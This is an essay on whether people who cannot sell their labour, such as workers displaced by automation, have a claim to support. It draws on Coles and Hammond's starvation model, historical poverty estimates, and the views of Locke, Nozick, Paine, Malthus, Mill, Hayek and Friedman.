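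In 1959 the economist Lionel McKenzie found a more general condition, which he called *irreducibility*. An economy meets it if no division of the population into two groups leaves one of them "unable to supply any goods which the other group wants". If the owners of land and machines wanted nothing that everyone else could supply, the economy would fail this condition. The second welfare theorem needs a similar one, so Hammond has to rule out "oligarchic" outcomes, in which one group is so rich that it would gain nothing even from free use of everything the others have. Mathematical economists therefore described the position of people with nothing to sell decades ago, but they mostly treated it as a case to exclude so that their proofs would work.

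In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, Coles and Hammond (1993) drop the survival assumption and ask what a perfectly competitive market then does. Tjalling Koopmans had raised the question in 1957 and suggested a "hard-boiled" approach in which people who can't afford to live are eliminated, but Coles and Hammond found that nobody had followed this up thoroughly. They thought the answer mattered for policy, because deaths from want caused by monopolies or government interference are an argument for freer markets, but the case for leaving markets alone is much weaker if people can die of want even in a perfect market.

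### Starvation in a perfect market

Their main example is a farming economy. Suppose 100 people grow corn, and each unit of corn takes 1 unit of land and 1 unit of labour. Extra labour can't make up for missing land. Each person can supply 4 units of labour and needs 1 unit of corn to live. There are 200 units of land, 2 per person on average, but 60 people own none and the other 40 own 5 each.

The land can yield 200 units of corn, twice what everybody needs. Farming all of it takes 200 units of labour, and the 100 people could supply 400. The landowners do 160 units of the work themselves and hire people for the other 40, which is enough work for 10 people. Sixty landless people compete for those 10 jobs. Anyone without a job offers to work for less, so the wage falls to 0.25 units of corn per unit of labour. At that wage, a worker's full 4 units of labour buys exactly 1 unit of corn. The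 wage can't go any lower, because workers couldn't survive on less. Each unit of corn costs 0.25 in wages, and farmers competing for land bid its rent up to the remaining 0.75.

Each landowner gets 1 unit of corn for working and 3.75 in rent, or 4.75 in total. Ten landless people have jobs and live on 1 unit each. The model can't predict which ten, since all sixty are alike. The supply of labour falls to 200 units, matching the demand, only after the other fifty starve.

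This outcome is Pareto efficient. The survivors eat all 200 units of corn. Feeding the other fifty people would take 50 units, which they couldn't grow themselves because every field is already in use. The corn would have to come from the landowners, who would be left with 3.5 units each instead of 4.75. That is still three and a half times what they need, but they would be worse off, so the change would not be a Pareto improvement. Coles and Hammond stress that no market has failed. Competition works perfectly, and it drives the wage down to the level at which half the population dies.

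The fifty can't support themselves in a separate economy either. Between them they have 200 units of labour but no land, so they would grow nothing. *Equilibria without the survival assumption* (2006) studies later models that relax that assumption, including some with a hierarchy of prices that lets people whose goods are worthless at the main prices still trade with one another. That wouldn't help people who have only labour and need food.

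The landowners need some of the landless. Without hired workers, they could farm only 160 units of land and would eat 4 units of corn each instead of 4.75. A labour-saving tool can remove that need. If a unit of corn takes only half a unit of labour, farming all the land takes 100 units of labour, which the landowners can easily supply. The economy still produces 200 units of corn, but in the model the wage is now zero and the rent is 1, so all sixty landless people starve and each landowner eats 5 units.

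Greater wealth doesn't change this. If the same land and labour yielded ten times as much, there would be 2,000 units of corn, twenty times what the whole population needs. The landowners would eat 50 units each, the wage would still be zero and the landless would still starve, though less than a twentieth of the corn would be enough to feed them. This case comes closest to the position of people with no labour to sell in a rich country.

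### What would keep everyone alive

Coles and Hammond show that redistribution can keep everyone alive whenever there is enough food. Land reform is the simplest method. If each person gets 2 units of land, each can grow 2 units of corn by working at half their capacity. Lump-sum transfers of money also work.

A tax on rent that funds an equal payment to everybody also prevents starvation. In the original example, a 50 per cent tax on rent raises 100 units of corn, enough to give each person 1 unit. Because nobody starves, there is far more labour than the land needs, so the wage falls to zero and rent rises to 1. Each landowner keeps 2.5 units of rent after tax and receives 1 unit from the state. The tax has to fall on rent because a tax on wages would raise nothing.

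| Of 100 people | Free market | Free market with labour-saving tool | Equal land | Rent tax and equal payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 50 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Wage per unit of labour | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corn for each original landowner | 4.75 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Corn for each landless person | 1 for ten, 0 for fifty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total corn | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The tax rate needed to provide everyone with subsistence equals the subsistence level divided by output per head. It is 50 per cent when the economy produces twice what people need and 5 per cent when it produces twenty times what they need. This supports Bruenig's view that existing tools are enough, though bare survival is a low standard.

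A food subsidy would not save anyone here. Suppose buyers pay a price of 1 for each unit of corn, and the government pays growers another 1, which it raises by taxing landlords. Growers now receive 2 per unit, so they compete harder for land. Rent rises from 0.75 to 1.75, the tax takes the extra 1, and landlords keep as much as before. The shop price and the wage stay the same. The subsidy adds no farmland, so there are still only ten jobs for sixty people. Even if food did become cheaper, the sixty would underbid one another until the wage again bought just enough to live on.

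That result depends on each field needing a fixed amount of labour. If extra weeding or planting could raise the harvest, a subsidy might lead farmers to hire more people. The equal payment also depends on the simplifying assumption that people don't mind working, so landowners can still get the help they need for nothing. In reality they would have to pay something. Coles and Hammond report that a version in which people choose how much to work gives essentially the same results. In that version, redistribution saves more people than a welfare programme financed by an income tax, because the tax discourages work.

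Coles and Hammond argue that private charity can fail the destitute even when others care about them, because donors face a *free-rider problem* in which each hopes that someone else will pay. Suppose that each of the 40 landowners would give up to 0.1 units of corn to save a stranger's life. Together they value that life at 4 units, and saving it costs 1, but no landowner will pay the whole unit alone. A tax of 0.025 units on each of them would cover the cost and leave them all better off by their own standards. Mass starvation is therefore efficient only if the landowners care very little about the dying. If they do care, the free market also leaves them worse off than they could be, and a compulsory welfare programme can be an improvement that everyone wants.

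Coles and Hammond think the main weakness of their work is its treatment of time. Everything in the model happens at once, while real malnutrition kills slowly, often by making people vulnerable to disease, and real famines build up as prices rise and villagers leave to look for food. They doubt that a more realistic model would change the main results. They also can't settle the question, associated with Thomas Malthus, of whether saving lives now means more hungry people later, though they note hopefully that people tend to have fewer children once they become moderately prosperous.

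The model includes a government that can tax rent, but it also leaves out the politics that would explain why a government would do so. In the version with the labour-saving tool, the tax would take 1.5 units of corn from each landowner to benefit people whose labour the landowners no longer need.

### Famine as a loss of entitlement

Coles and Hammond wrote their paper for a book in honour of the economist Amartya Sen, whose work on famine had drawn attention to the survival assumption. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen argued that people starve when they lose their *entitlement* to food, even if food is plentiful nearby. A person's entitlement is everything they can legally obtain by using what they own, whether they grow it, buy it, earn it or claim it from the state. A farmer loses it when his crop fails, and a labourer can lose it without a crop failure if the price of rice rises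 much faster than his wage.

Sen's best-known case is the famine of 1943 in Bengal, then part of British India. The official estimate of deaths was 1.5 million, and Sen's was about 3 million. By his figures, the province had only about 5 per cent less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and 13 per cent more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and rural wages had not kept pace. Farm labourers and fishermen suffered badly because they had to buy rice with what they earned. Sharecroppers were also poor, but they did better because they were paid with part of the crop.

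Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot had already made this argument before Sen. He governed the Limousin region of France during the famine of 1770, and he blamed the famine largely on a lack of purchasing power rather than a shortage of grain.

But Bengal was nothing like a perfect market. The British authorities had confiscated boats and removed rice from coastal districts to keep them out of Japanese hands. Other provinces restricted grain exports, and the government gave priority to feeding Calcutta's war workers. Some critics, including the economist Peter Bowbrick, also reject Sen's harvest figures and think there was a serious shortage. Markets can themselves make a famine worse. Martin Ravallion's study of the 1974 famine in Bangladesh found that traders had held back too much rice because they expected a worse shortage than occurred.

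These cases support Sen's claim that food supply alone does not determine who eats, but they do not show that a well-functioning market has ever caused a famine by itself. The Coles and Hammond model shows that such a market could, if many people had nothing but their labour and nobody intervened.

Political failure may matter most, since governments can usually end a famine by giving people food, cash or paid work. Sen observed that there has never been a famine in a functioning democracy with a free press, where rulers have to face voters and newspapers report the deaths. He also thought that unemployed people in rich countries can still buy food because governments guarantee them an income through social security, not because average wealth is high.

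## Poverty as the starting point of history

When a rich country guarantees an income to people who can't earn one, it may be doing them a kindness or giving them something they have a right to. One argument that it is a kindness is that almost everyone was once poor, so people who are poor now have missed out on new wealth, and nobody has taken anything from them. Whether this argument is sound depends partly on how poor most people were in the past, which economic historians dispute, and partly on what counts as a loss.

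### Estimates of poverty since 1820

Michail Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty* (2021), estimates that 76 per cent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 10 per cent in 2018. He counts people as extremely poor if they could not afford a tiny space to live, a little heating and enough food to prevent malnutrition. The rate did not fall below half until 1955. Because the population grew more than sevenfold, the number of extremely poor people was almost the same in 2018 (764 million) as in 1820 (757 million), after peaking at 2 billion in 1995.

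Moatsos estimates what survival cost and how many people could not pay for it. For the cost, he adapts the method in *Absolute Poverty* (2017), by the economic historian Robert Allen. A computer uses local prices to find the cheapest mix of foods that supplies 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day. Moatsos then adds allowances for vitamins, minerals, housing, clothing and fuel. This gives each country its own poverty line for each year. In 2018 the lines ranged from about $1 to $7 a day at comparable prices. The food prices come from an International Labour Organization survey that ran from 1924 to 2008. For other years he uses general price indices.

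Counting the poor is harder because household surveys supply incomes only from about 1980. For the nineteenth century, Moatsos has to start from a modern average income and project it backwards using the growth of national output. If a survey found an average income of $10 a day in 1980, and output per head in 1880 was a fifth as high, the estimated average for 1880 would be $2. With a poverty line of $1.90 and incomes about as unequal as they are in many countries today, about 60 per cent of people would have been below the line.

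The output and inequality figures are both shaky that far back. Before 1884 his poverty lines cover on average only 23 per cent of the world's population, and he fills the gaps with trends from the same region. He gives all his regional figures for 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades.

Estimates of past poverty also depend on the choice of poverty line. Moatsos gets a rate of 79 per cent for 1820 if he applies a single line of $1.90 a day everywhere, as the World Bank used to do. An older estimate by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson was 84 per cent. The American Economic Association reports that Martin Ravallion, who helped to develop the Bank's measure, called Allen's alternative a "step backwards". The line affects modern counts as well. When the Bank raised its line in June 2025, its count of the extremely poor rose by 125 million, although, as Our World in Data's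 *The latest World Bank data counts 125 million more people* points out, the world had not become poorer.

### Was extreme poverty normal?

Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, reject estimates that project incomes backwards from national output, because output figures miss much of the food and fuel that people grow or gather for themselves. If a landlord fences off a forest and sells the timber, measured output rises, but the villagers who used the forest become poorer. In India, output per head rose by 27 per cent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions of people and life expectancy fell by a fifth.

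Allen later avoided this problem by using old price records and social tables, which list how many households of each kind there were and what they earned. His results, as Sullivan and Hickel report them, differ greatly from those of Moatsos.

| Share of people in extreme poverty | Moatsos | Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 80% in 1820 | 5–10% in 1688 and none by the 19th century (England) |
| India | 65% in 1820 | 23% in 1810 (based on Bihar) |
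| United States | 26% in 1850 | None in the mid-19th century |

Part of the gap probably comes from the poverty lines. Moatsos's British line is nearly $5 a day throughout the nineteenth century, while Allen assumes that people spent less on clothes and lighting before about 1840, when both cost more and social expectations were lower. Allen's line also takes little to clear. His American figure includes enslaved people, whose consumption he places just above the line.

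Sullivan and Hickel also compare what an unskilled city labourer would earn in 250 days with what a family of four needed to get by for a year. In most of the regions they study, labourers usually earned more than a family needed, except during wars, famines and dispossession. Wages in Ghana fell by 81 per cent between the 1720s and the 1860s, as the Atlantic slave trade drove up prices and sent refugees to the coast. Forced labourers in Mexico in the 1520s received 3 per cent of what a family needed. Sullivan and Hickel conclude that extreme poverty is a symptom of social upheaval, and that the spread of capitalism from about 1500 made it much worse. They concede that the 250 days are a guess and that the institutions that kept wage records may not have been typical employers.

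*Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024) agrees that the popular picture, in which 90 per cent of humanity was destitute until the nineteenth century, is wrong. But it defines capitalism by competitive markets, secure property and sustained growth in output per head, and by that definition only England, and possibly the Netherlands, had become capitalist before 1800. Wages in London held up after 1500, while in most other European cities they fell back from the high level they had reached after the Black Death, when so many workers had died that employers had to compete for the survivors.

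The paper adds two cases. Unskilled labourers in Japan earned less than subsistence from 1741 to 1865, although the country was closed to Western influence until American warships arrived in 1853. In the Aztec Empire just before the Spanish conquest, about 51 per cent of people were below the line and another 43 per cent were exactly on it.

Much of the disagreement over capitalism is about how to define it. Sullivan and Hickel follow historians who treat the whole Atlantic trading system as capitalist from the sixteenth century, so the slave trade counts against capitalism. The 2024 paper blames much of the same suffering on older institutions that Spain and Portugal carried overseas, and acknowledges that no evidence can prove a definition false. Japan is better evidence, because it suggests that a large group of workers could be destitute for over a century without European interference.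 Northern India is equally good evidence for the other side, since its labourers lived well above subsistence in the seventeenth century.

The two sides agree that most people in the past were not starving but were poor by modern standards, and that some regions were far worse off than others. They also agree that Indian living standards fell as European power expanded there, and that the later gains were huge. By the 2000s, on Sullivan and Hickel's own measure, an unskilled European labourer earned on average 22 times what a family needed for subsistence.

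### From history to justice

The urban writer Jane Jacobs wrote in 1969 that "poverty has no causes. Only prosperity has causes", and compared poverty to cold, which is only the absence of heat. In *What causes poverty?*, Popik traces a popular slogan to Jacobs and to Madsen Pirie of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. In the institute's *Common Error No. 61* (2008), Pirie calls poverty "the rest state" and rejects the belief that some people's wealth causes other people's poverty.

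Jacobs and Pirie were writing about causes, and turning their point into a claim about justice takes further steps. If poverty came first, only wealth needs explaining. People who became rich through trade created their wealth and took nothing from those they never traded with. If people can demand something as a matter of justice only from those who have made them worse off, anyone left out of trade can ask the rich for charity but has no right to their money.

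The claim that wealth needs explaining is right about humanity as a whole, since sustained growth is recent and most societies never had it. But a particular person's poverty can still have a cause, and poverty amid wealth needs explaining. The slave trade made Ghana's labourers poorer, and a translator becomes poorer when clients switch to AI. The economist Fred Foldvary (2020), by contrast, calls prosperity the natural condition in *Which Is Natural* and says landowners and costly restrictions on production have spoiled it. The wage evidence gives this view little support, because it shows ordinary people getting by rather than prospering.

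Whether the rich took anything from the poor depends on which rich and which poor people are meant. The development economist Peter Bauer, quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, observed that the poorest groups in Africa were those with the fewest outside contacts, so Western trade could hardly have impoverished them. This is a good defence of trade, but it does not apply to people whom Europeans conquered or enslaved.

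It is less clear how much conquest enriched Europe. The 2024 paper cites research suggesting that Britain exported up to 30 or 40 per cent of its additional industrial output between 1660 and 1815, mainly to the Americas, Asia and Africa. It also cites historians who think that colonial gold and silver held back Spain and Portugal. But the case for compensation does not depend on whether Europe gained, since a thief owes compensation even if he wasted the money. The harder problem is that such a claim belongs to the victims and their heirs, and holds only against the wrongdoers and those who inherited from them. Someone who loses her job in 2035 may not be descended from any victim, and the owner of the machine that replaces her may have wronged nobody.

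The step about harm is a moral principle, so historical evidence can't test it. Many philosophers reject it, including those who derive justice from a fair agreement among everyone. Even someone who accepts it has to say what "worse off" means. That requires a *baseline*, the situation we compare with a person's present one to decide whether others have harmed or helped them.

### Four baselines for one person

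Ruth is 45 and packed boxes in a warehouse until robots took over. No other work she can do would pay for her food. She has no savings, and all the usable land around her has an owner. Her country produces $100,000 a year per head but has no welfare state, so she lives on $3,000 a year from a charity. We could judge whether she has lost anything by comparing her life with life before markets, life where land was free for anyone to use, life with an equal share of natural resources, or life in a society that had developed under other rules.

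A person living on $3 a day, the World Bank's current poverty line, has about $1,100 a year. Many people in the past had somewhat more, but most probably had less than Ruth's $3,000. By this comparison she has lost nothing as long as the charity keeps paying. If it stops, she has no income at all. She is then worse off than her distant ancestors, who were poor but could hunt, gather or plant their own food, because the land now belongs to other people. So even this baseline, the one most favourable to the rich, gives her a claim to about $1,100 a year.

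Comparing what people have now with what they would have had before markets gives an awkward result for those who could never have supported themselves. Someone with a severe disability would have had nothing unless others fed them, so by this standard they could claim nothing now. The comparison is also hard to apply to whole populations, because hunting and gathering probably supported fewer than ten million people worldwide, and most people alive today would not exist without farming and trade.

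In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke gave the classic account of how anyone could come to own land that nobody had made. He argued that people own their labour, and that they come to own a piece of land by working it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He compared this to drinking from a river, which injures nobody because a whole river of the same water remains. Locke thought private farming also helped people without land, because it raised output so much that an English day labourer lived better than a king in America.

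Taken literally, Locke's condition fails for Ruth, because nobody has left her any land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. With hand tools and no fertiliser, a plot of that size might yield 300 kilograms of grain a year, or 0.8 kilograms a day, slightly more than an adult needs to survive. So free access to land would leave her little better off than people were before markets, though in Locke's day an Englishman who could reach the American frontier might have done much better.

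The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that John Locke's condition, that anyone who takes land must leave enough and as good for others, is impossible to satisfy if read literally. Suppose people take plots one after another until none are left. Whoever takes the last plot leaves nothing for the next person and so breaks the condition. But whoever took the plot before left the last taker unable to take land without breaking it, and so also made him worse off. The same reasoning applies back to the first settler, so nobody could ever own anything.

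Nozick therefore proposed a weaker condition. A person may take land if those who can no longer use it freely are no worse off overall, counting what they gain from living in an economy with private property but not their lost chance to become owners. He thought the gains were so large, and life without property so poor, that markets would break this condition only in a catastrophe. One benefit he listed was that private property gives unpopular people many possible employers, so they don't have to persuade any single person or group to hire them. This doesn't help Ruth, because nobody will hire her at a wage she can live on.

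Nozick also gave an example that supports Ruth. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even if he did nothing to cause the drought. Without charity, Ruth is much like a thirsty traveller. Nozick would add that a chemist who invents a drug and refuses to sell it takes nothing from the sick, because they are no worse off than if he had never invented it. The people who wrote the robots' software could make the same argument, but the owners of the land, minerals and energy that the robots use could not.

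G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, attacked the weaker condition in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). Suppose two people, A and B, each gather 10 units of food a year from common land. A then takes all the land and organises the work better, so that together they produce 31 units. A pays B 11 and keeps 20. B has gained a unit, which meets Nozick's condition, but B now has to obey A. B might also have taken the land first and kept the 20 units himself. He might have been the better organiser, or the two might have owned the land together and taken 15.5 units each. Nozick compares B's position only with the land staying unowned, and Cohen saw no reason why B should accept a rule of first come, first served.

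If A buys a machine and no longer needs B, Nozick's condition requires A to make sure that B still gets 10 units. B can claim no more than that, even if A's harvest grows to 4,000.

Nozick's defenders can reply that B had no right to the chance he missed, and that shared ownership would let any one person block everybody else. Cohen, who knew this, imagined Able, who can produce food, and Infirm, who can produce nothing, as joint owners of the land. Able needs Infirm's consent to use it, so Infirm can bargain for a share of the food despite having no labour to offer. That would give people like Ruth *leverage*, the power to get something by withholding what others need. But Able can do nothing with his own abilities until Infirm agrees.

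Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, wanted to compensate people for lost land without dividing it up. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797) he argued that the earth in its uncultivated state was the common property of humanity. Farmers owned their improvements but not the ground itself, so every landowner owed the community rent for it. He proposed a national fund that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 (a little over half a farm labourer's yearly wage) and £10 a year from the age of 50. Paine insisted that these payments were "not charity but a right". A tax on inheritances, mostly at 10 per cent, would fund them.

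Paine also denied that poverty came first. He thought civilised life had created both great wealth and great misery, and that Native Americans lived far better than the European poor, though worse than the rich. His principle was that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began. That principle alone would give Ruth only the $1,100 baseline. An equal share of rent would give her more, because rent reflects what land is worth in a modern economy. If natural resources earn a tenth of her country's income, her share would be $10,000 a year, and more if machines make land and energy more valuable.

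Paine's scheme would need changing for someone in Ruth's position. He meant the £15 to set young people up, perhaps with a cow and some tools, and he expected them to earn their living until their pensions began at 50. Ruth would have to wait five years for hers. An equal share of natural resources also excludes what people have made, including the machines that replaced her. Part of the rent on a city plot exists because people live and work nearby, so it isn't purely a gift of nature.

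**Other rules.** Hickel's *A letter to Steven Pinker* compares the actual history with a world in which poor countries had been free to industrialise on their own terms. He says he would judge the history very differently if workers had willingly adopted capitalism, kept their common land and received a fair share of what they produced. Under such rules, Ruth's family might have owned part of the warehouse or the robots. She might have $50,000 a year, or the country might have grown more slowly and left her with less than the charity gives her. Nobody can calculate what she would have had, so this baseline is more useful for asking which rules to adopt now than for measuring what anyone has lost.

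Of the four, the equal share of resources seems the best measure of what Ruth has lost. Courts and police keep her off other people's land today, so the measure doesn't depend on finding a historical crime. It also values that exclusion at today's prices, while the baseline of life before markets values it at what a forager could have gathered. But it can't settle whether she should share in the wealth created by other people's inventions, which could be most of the wealth in an automated economy.

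### When ending poverty costs almost nothing

In theory, the rich world could already end extreme poverty cheaply. About 817 million people were below the World Bank's line of $3 a day in 2024, according to Our World in Data. Giving each of them the full $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, roughly half of one per cent of world output at comparable prices. Most of them already have part of that amount, so filling the gap would take less, though delivering the money would add to the cost.

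AI could make the sum needed to end poverty trivial even for a few donors. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers American billionaires giving 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad. If that wealth doubled 16 times, the gift could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. If the economy doubled every few months, as some people expect after AGI, those 16 doublings would take only a few years.

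If the poor have no claim in justice, they cannot demand help, however little it would cost. On this view, a billionaire who refused to save a million lives with an hour's income would be unkind but would wrong nobody, and a government that taxed him to save them would be taking what was his. Some libertarians accept this, but many other people see it as a reason to doubt that only harm creates claims. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so. On his view, the duty becomes harder to escape as the sacrifice required gets smaller.

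Schmidtz (2024), in *Poverty*, thinks Singer should have asked what made whole societies safe from famine, not how much each of us should sacrifice. His answer is that governments protected people's right to produce and sell, which has a much better record than a right to be fed. History largely supports him, since farmers who expect officials to seize their crops stop planting them. But a right to produce feeds only people who have land or tools to use, or who can sell their work. Ruth already has that right, and she earns less from it than her food costs.

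The gap between the baselines also widens as a country grows richer. If output rises tenfold to $1 million a head, Ruth's claim based on life before markets is still about $1,100, but falls from 1.1 per cent to 0.11 per cent of average income. Her equal share of resources would rise to $100,000 if resources still earned a tenth of income. A generous charity might give her more than either amount, but she would have no right to continued payments.

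## What classical liberals say is owed to people who cannot trade

Under the strictest view of property rights, Ruth's charity would do her no wrong if it stopped paying her tomorrow. Classical liberals, who favour private property, free markets and limited government, have argued about that view for more than three centuries. Some thought a destitute person could only ask for help, while others thought the law should guarantee it. Each had a particular kind of poor person in mind, rarely someone like Ruth.

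### Malthus's feast

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the harshest answer in 1803, in the second edition of his book on population. He described a man "born into a world already possessed" whose parents cannot feed him. If society does "not want his labour", the man "has no claim of right to the smallest portion of food". Malthus wrote that nature had laid no place for him at her feast, and that if the guests kindly made room for him, others would come and demand the same until there was too little for anyone. He cut the passage from every later edition. Collins reprints it in *Malthus and the feast* and quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who blamed the paragraph for the general rejection of Malthus's work.

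Malthus was attacking an existing system of poor relief. English law had long obliged each parish to support its poor, and in the 1790s many parishes began to top up low wages according to family size. In 1796 the prime minister, William Pitt, introduced a bill to make this official. The Spectator's *Malthus and His Work* quotes his wish to make such relief "a matter of right and honour". Pitt withdrew the bill, but the practice spread, and spending on the poor roughly doubled between the mid-1780s and 1803. Malthus believed that the payments led labourers to marry young and have more children than the country could feed.

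Malthus cut the passage about nature's feast from later editions of *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, but in the 1826 edition he still wanted the country to "disclaim the right of the poor to support". Under his plan, no child of a marriage that took place more than a year after the new law could ever receive parish relief, and clergymen would warn couples of this before they married. A man who married without the means to raise a family and fell into poverty would have to rely on private charity and be grateful for it. Malthus worried that donors would give too freely and encourage idleness, not that they would give too little.

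Malthus denied the right to support because he thought that the poor man had ignored a clear warning, and that meeting his claim would create more claimants than anyone could feed. In an appendix to a later edition, Malthus considered an argument he took from William Godwin, that the mutton on his own plate would do more good to a labourer who had eaten no meat for a week. He called this argument irresistible when taken by itself. If meeting such needs did not multiply them, he wrote, he would "not have the smallest hesitation in most fully allowing the right".

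Neither ground applies to Ruth. She lost her job to robots, and nobody warned her that this could happen when she was choosing how to live. Her country has far more than it needs to feed everyone, and in most rich countries women now have fewer than the roughly two children each needed to keep the population steady. By Malthus's own test, she seems to have the right that he refused to the labourers of 1803.

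The essayist William Hazlitt published a furious reply to Malthus in 1807. He asked why only the poor should have to suffer to keep the population down if the law of nature applied to everyone. He pointed out that English law recognised a poor man's right to live by his labour. But he agreed with Malthus that a poor man had no claim to what someone else produced "without some compensation in return". Hazlitt was defending people who could work but whose employers paid them too little. Ruth has no compensation to offer, so his argument gives her no claim either.

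### Locke's title to another's plenty

John Locke had given Ruth a stronger claim more than a century earlier. In the first of his *Two Treatises of Government*, he attacked Robert Filmer, who traced the absolute power of kings to God's gift of the world to Adam. Locke argued that even if Adam had owned everything, he would have had no right to starve the rest of humanity into obedience, because God had never given anyone property of that kind. Locke wrote that justice entitles people to what they honestly produce or inherit, but charity gives anyone with no other way to live "a title to so much out of another's plenty" as they need to escape extreme want. He compared an owner who uses a hungry man's need to make him a servant to a robber who holds a dagger to his victim's throat.

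Locke's use of "title" for charity is odd to modern ears, since a holder can enforce a title and a donor can refuse charity. Lamb and Thompson review the dispute in *The Meaning of Charity in Locke's Political Thought*. Several scholars think Locke was following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever people have in great excess belongs by natural law to the poor. Jeremy Waldron concludes that neither the rich nor the government may stop the desperate from taking this excess. Lamb and Thompson are less sure, because the passage has no counterpart in Locke's main chapter on property, and in 1667 he accepted a law against giving money to beggars, though he thought giving to them was a duty. They conclude that he saw charity mainly as an attitude that Christians should have.

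Forde, in *The Charitable John Locke* (2009), thinks Locke kept charity separate from justice, and left it out of the main chapter partly because a duty to give might reward people who refused to work. Locke's later advice to the government on poor relief fits this reading. He proposed forced naval service for able-bodied men caught begging, but also a fine for any parish that let someone die for lack of relief. The fine suggests he thought officials could enforce at least a bare minimum for the old, the sick and the unlucky, who could not help themselves.

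Ruth qualifies because she has no other way to live, but Locke's title would only keep her out of extreme want, however rich the owners became. One advantage over later proposals is that the title depends on how much the owners can spare, so it does not weaken as the number of claimants grows, provided there is enough for everyone. Forde adds that the duty is unusually strong in this passage because Adam is the only person with anything to give. If a few companies owned the machines that did nearly all the work, they would be closer to Adam's position than any landlord Locke knew.

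### Mill and the workhouse

Parliament rewrote the Poor Law in 1834, partly under Malthus's influence. It kept public relief but meant to confine able-bodied people who needed it to workhouses, where conditions had to be worse than those of the poorest labourer who supported himself. The officials who designed this rule called it *less eligibility*, because "eligible" then meant desirable.

John Stuart Mill defended both public relief and private charity in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought destitution created one of the strongest claims to help, and he wanted the law to guarantee subsistence to everyone, including people fit to work. He argued that charity was a poor substitute for this guarantee because private donors gave lavishly in some places and let people starve in others. He also argued that because the state had to feed criminals in prison, refusing to feed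 the innocent poor would reward crime. He thought officials should give everyone in need the same minimum, since "the dispensers of public relief have no business to be inquisitors," and leave it to private donors to decide who deserved more.

Mill thought the public had a duty to support people who could not support themselves, based on the general good and in large part on prudence. He expected most claimants to be labourers who could soon find work again, and he relied on less eligibility (keeping relief less attractive than a job) to send them back to work. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that people who received parish relief should also lose the right to vote, because those who could not support themselves should have no say over other people's money. British law barred them from voting until 1918.

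### Hayek's floor and Friedman's tax

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and prominent critic of socialist planning, accepted a guaranteed minimum throughout his career. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a society as rich as Britain could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy and able to work. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1970s), he described a uniform minimum income, paid "outside the market" to anyone who for any reason could not earn enough to live on. This wording covers Ruth as well as people with disabilities.

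Hayek gave several reasons for guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. People might feel a moral duty to help those who cannot help themselves, or want insurance against a risk that everyone faces. He thought large, mobile societies needed a minimum because their members could no longer rely on the village or clan they were born into. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he added that better-off people needed protection against "acts of desperation on the part of the needy". But he did not accept that the poor had a claim of justice against the market. Prices and wages result from millions of separate decisions, so in his view low earnings are unjust only if someone broke the rules.

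He also said that the minimum had to be the same for everybody, and that governments should not use it as a first step towards deciding what each group ought to earn. He acknowledged that a rich country could not offer it to the whole world, so a generous minimum would mean restricting immigration.

Milton Friedman's version worked through the income tax. When he published *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962, the first $600 of an American's income was free of tax. Someone who earned less than that left part of this allowance unused, and Friedman proposed paying them half of the unused amount. A person with no income would receive $300, and a person who earned $200 would receive another $200, for a total of $400. Below $600, each extra dollar earned would leave a person 50 cents better off. The payment would replace the existing mixture of welfare programmes and would go to people because they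 were poor, not because they were old or worked on farms.

Friedman justified public relief of poverty on grounds of prudence and fellow feeling. The sight of poverty distressed him, but voluntary giving suffered from the same free-rider problem that Coles and Hammond found among the landowners in their model, so he thought people might agree to contribute only if everyone else had to. He estimated that raising roughly the poorest fifth of American households to the income of the household just above them would cost less than half of what government already spent on welfare.

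### Private charity alone

Other libertarians reject any compulsory minimum. Robert Nozick argued that taxing earnings is like forcing people to work for someone else. Apart from his weak version of Locke's condition on taking land, he left the destitute to rely on voluntary giving. The American economist Murray Rothbard, in *For a New Liberty* (1973), praised the Mormon Church as a model because its welfare plan expected members to support themselves if they were physically able.

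Nozick's comparison of taxation to forced labour fits a nurse's wages better than income from a warehouse full of robots, because the warehouse's owner can receive that income without working. Nozick could answer that people are entitled to their property as well as their labour, but his own condition that claiming land must not leave others worse off would limit that answer. Charity is also much smaller than public support. Americans gave about $590 billion to charities of all kinds in 2024, including churches, universities and museums, which was well under half of what Social Security paid out.

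*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Mankind* (2026), an essay published by the Libertarian Alliance in Britain, concedes that a basic income is neither absurd nor economically impossible, though it might make people passive and easier for officials to control. It mainly argues that displaced workers won't need one, because automation should bring the price of most services close to zero. A former solicitor who collects supermarket trolleys may then live better than he did before. If there were no demand even for that work, companies might supply goods in return for people's attention, as Google does, or households might meet their own needs with cheap second-hand machines.

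Cheaper food, such as the bread from Rosa's bakery, is no use to someone with no money. Advertisers pay for people's attention mostly because those people might buy something, so they would pay little for Ruth's. The essay suggests that religious and ethical groups might pay to reach her, which is possible, but her meals would then depend on how much those groups wanted to convert her. Second-hand machines could make her self-sufficient only if she also had land and the energy to run them.

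### When claimants outnumber earners

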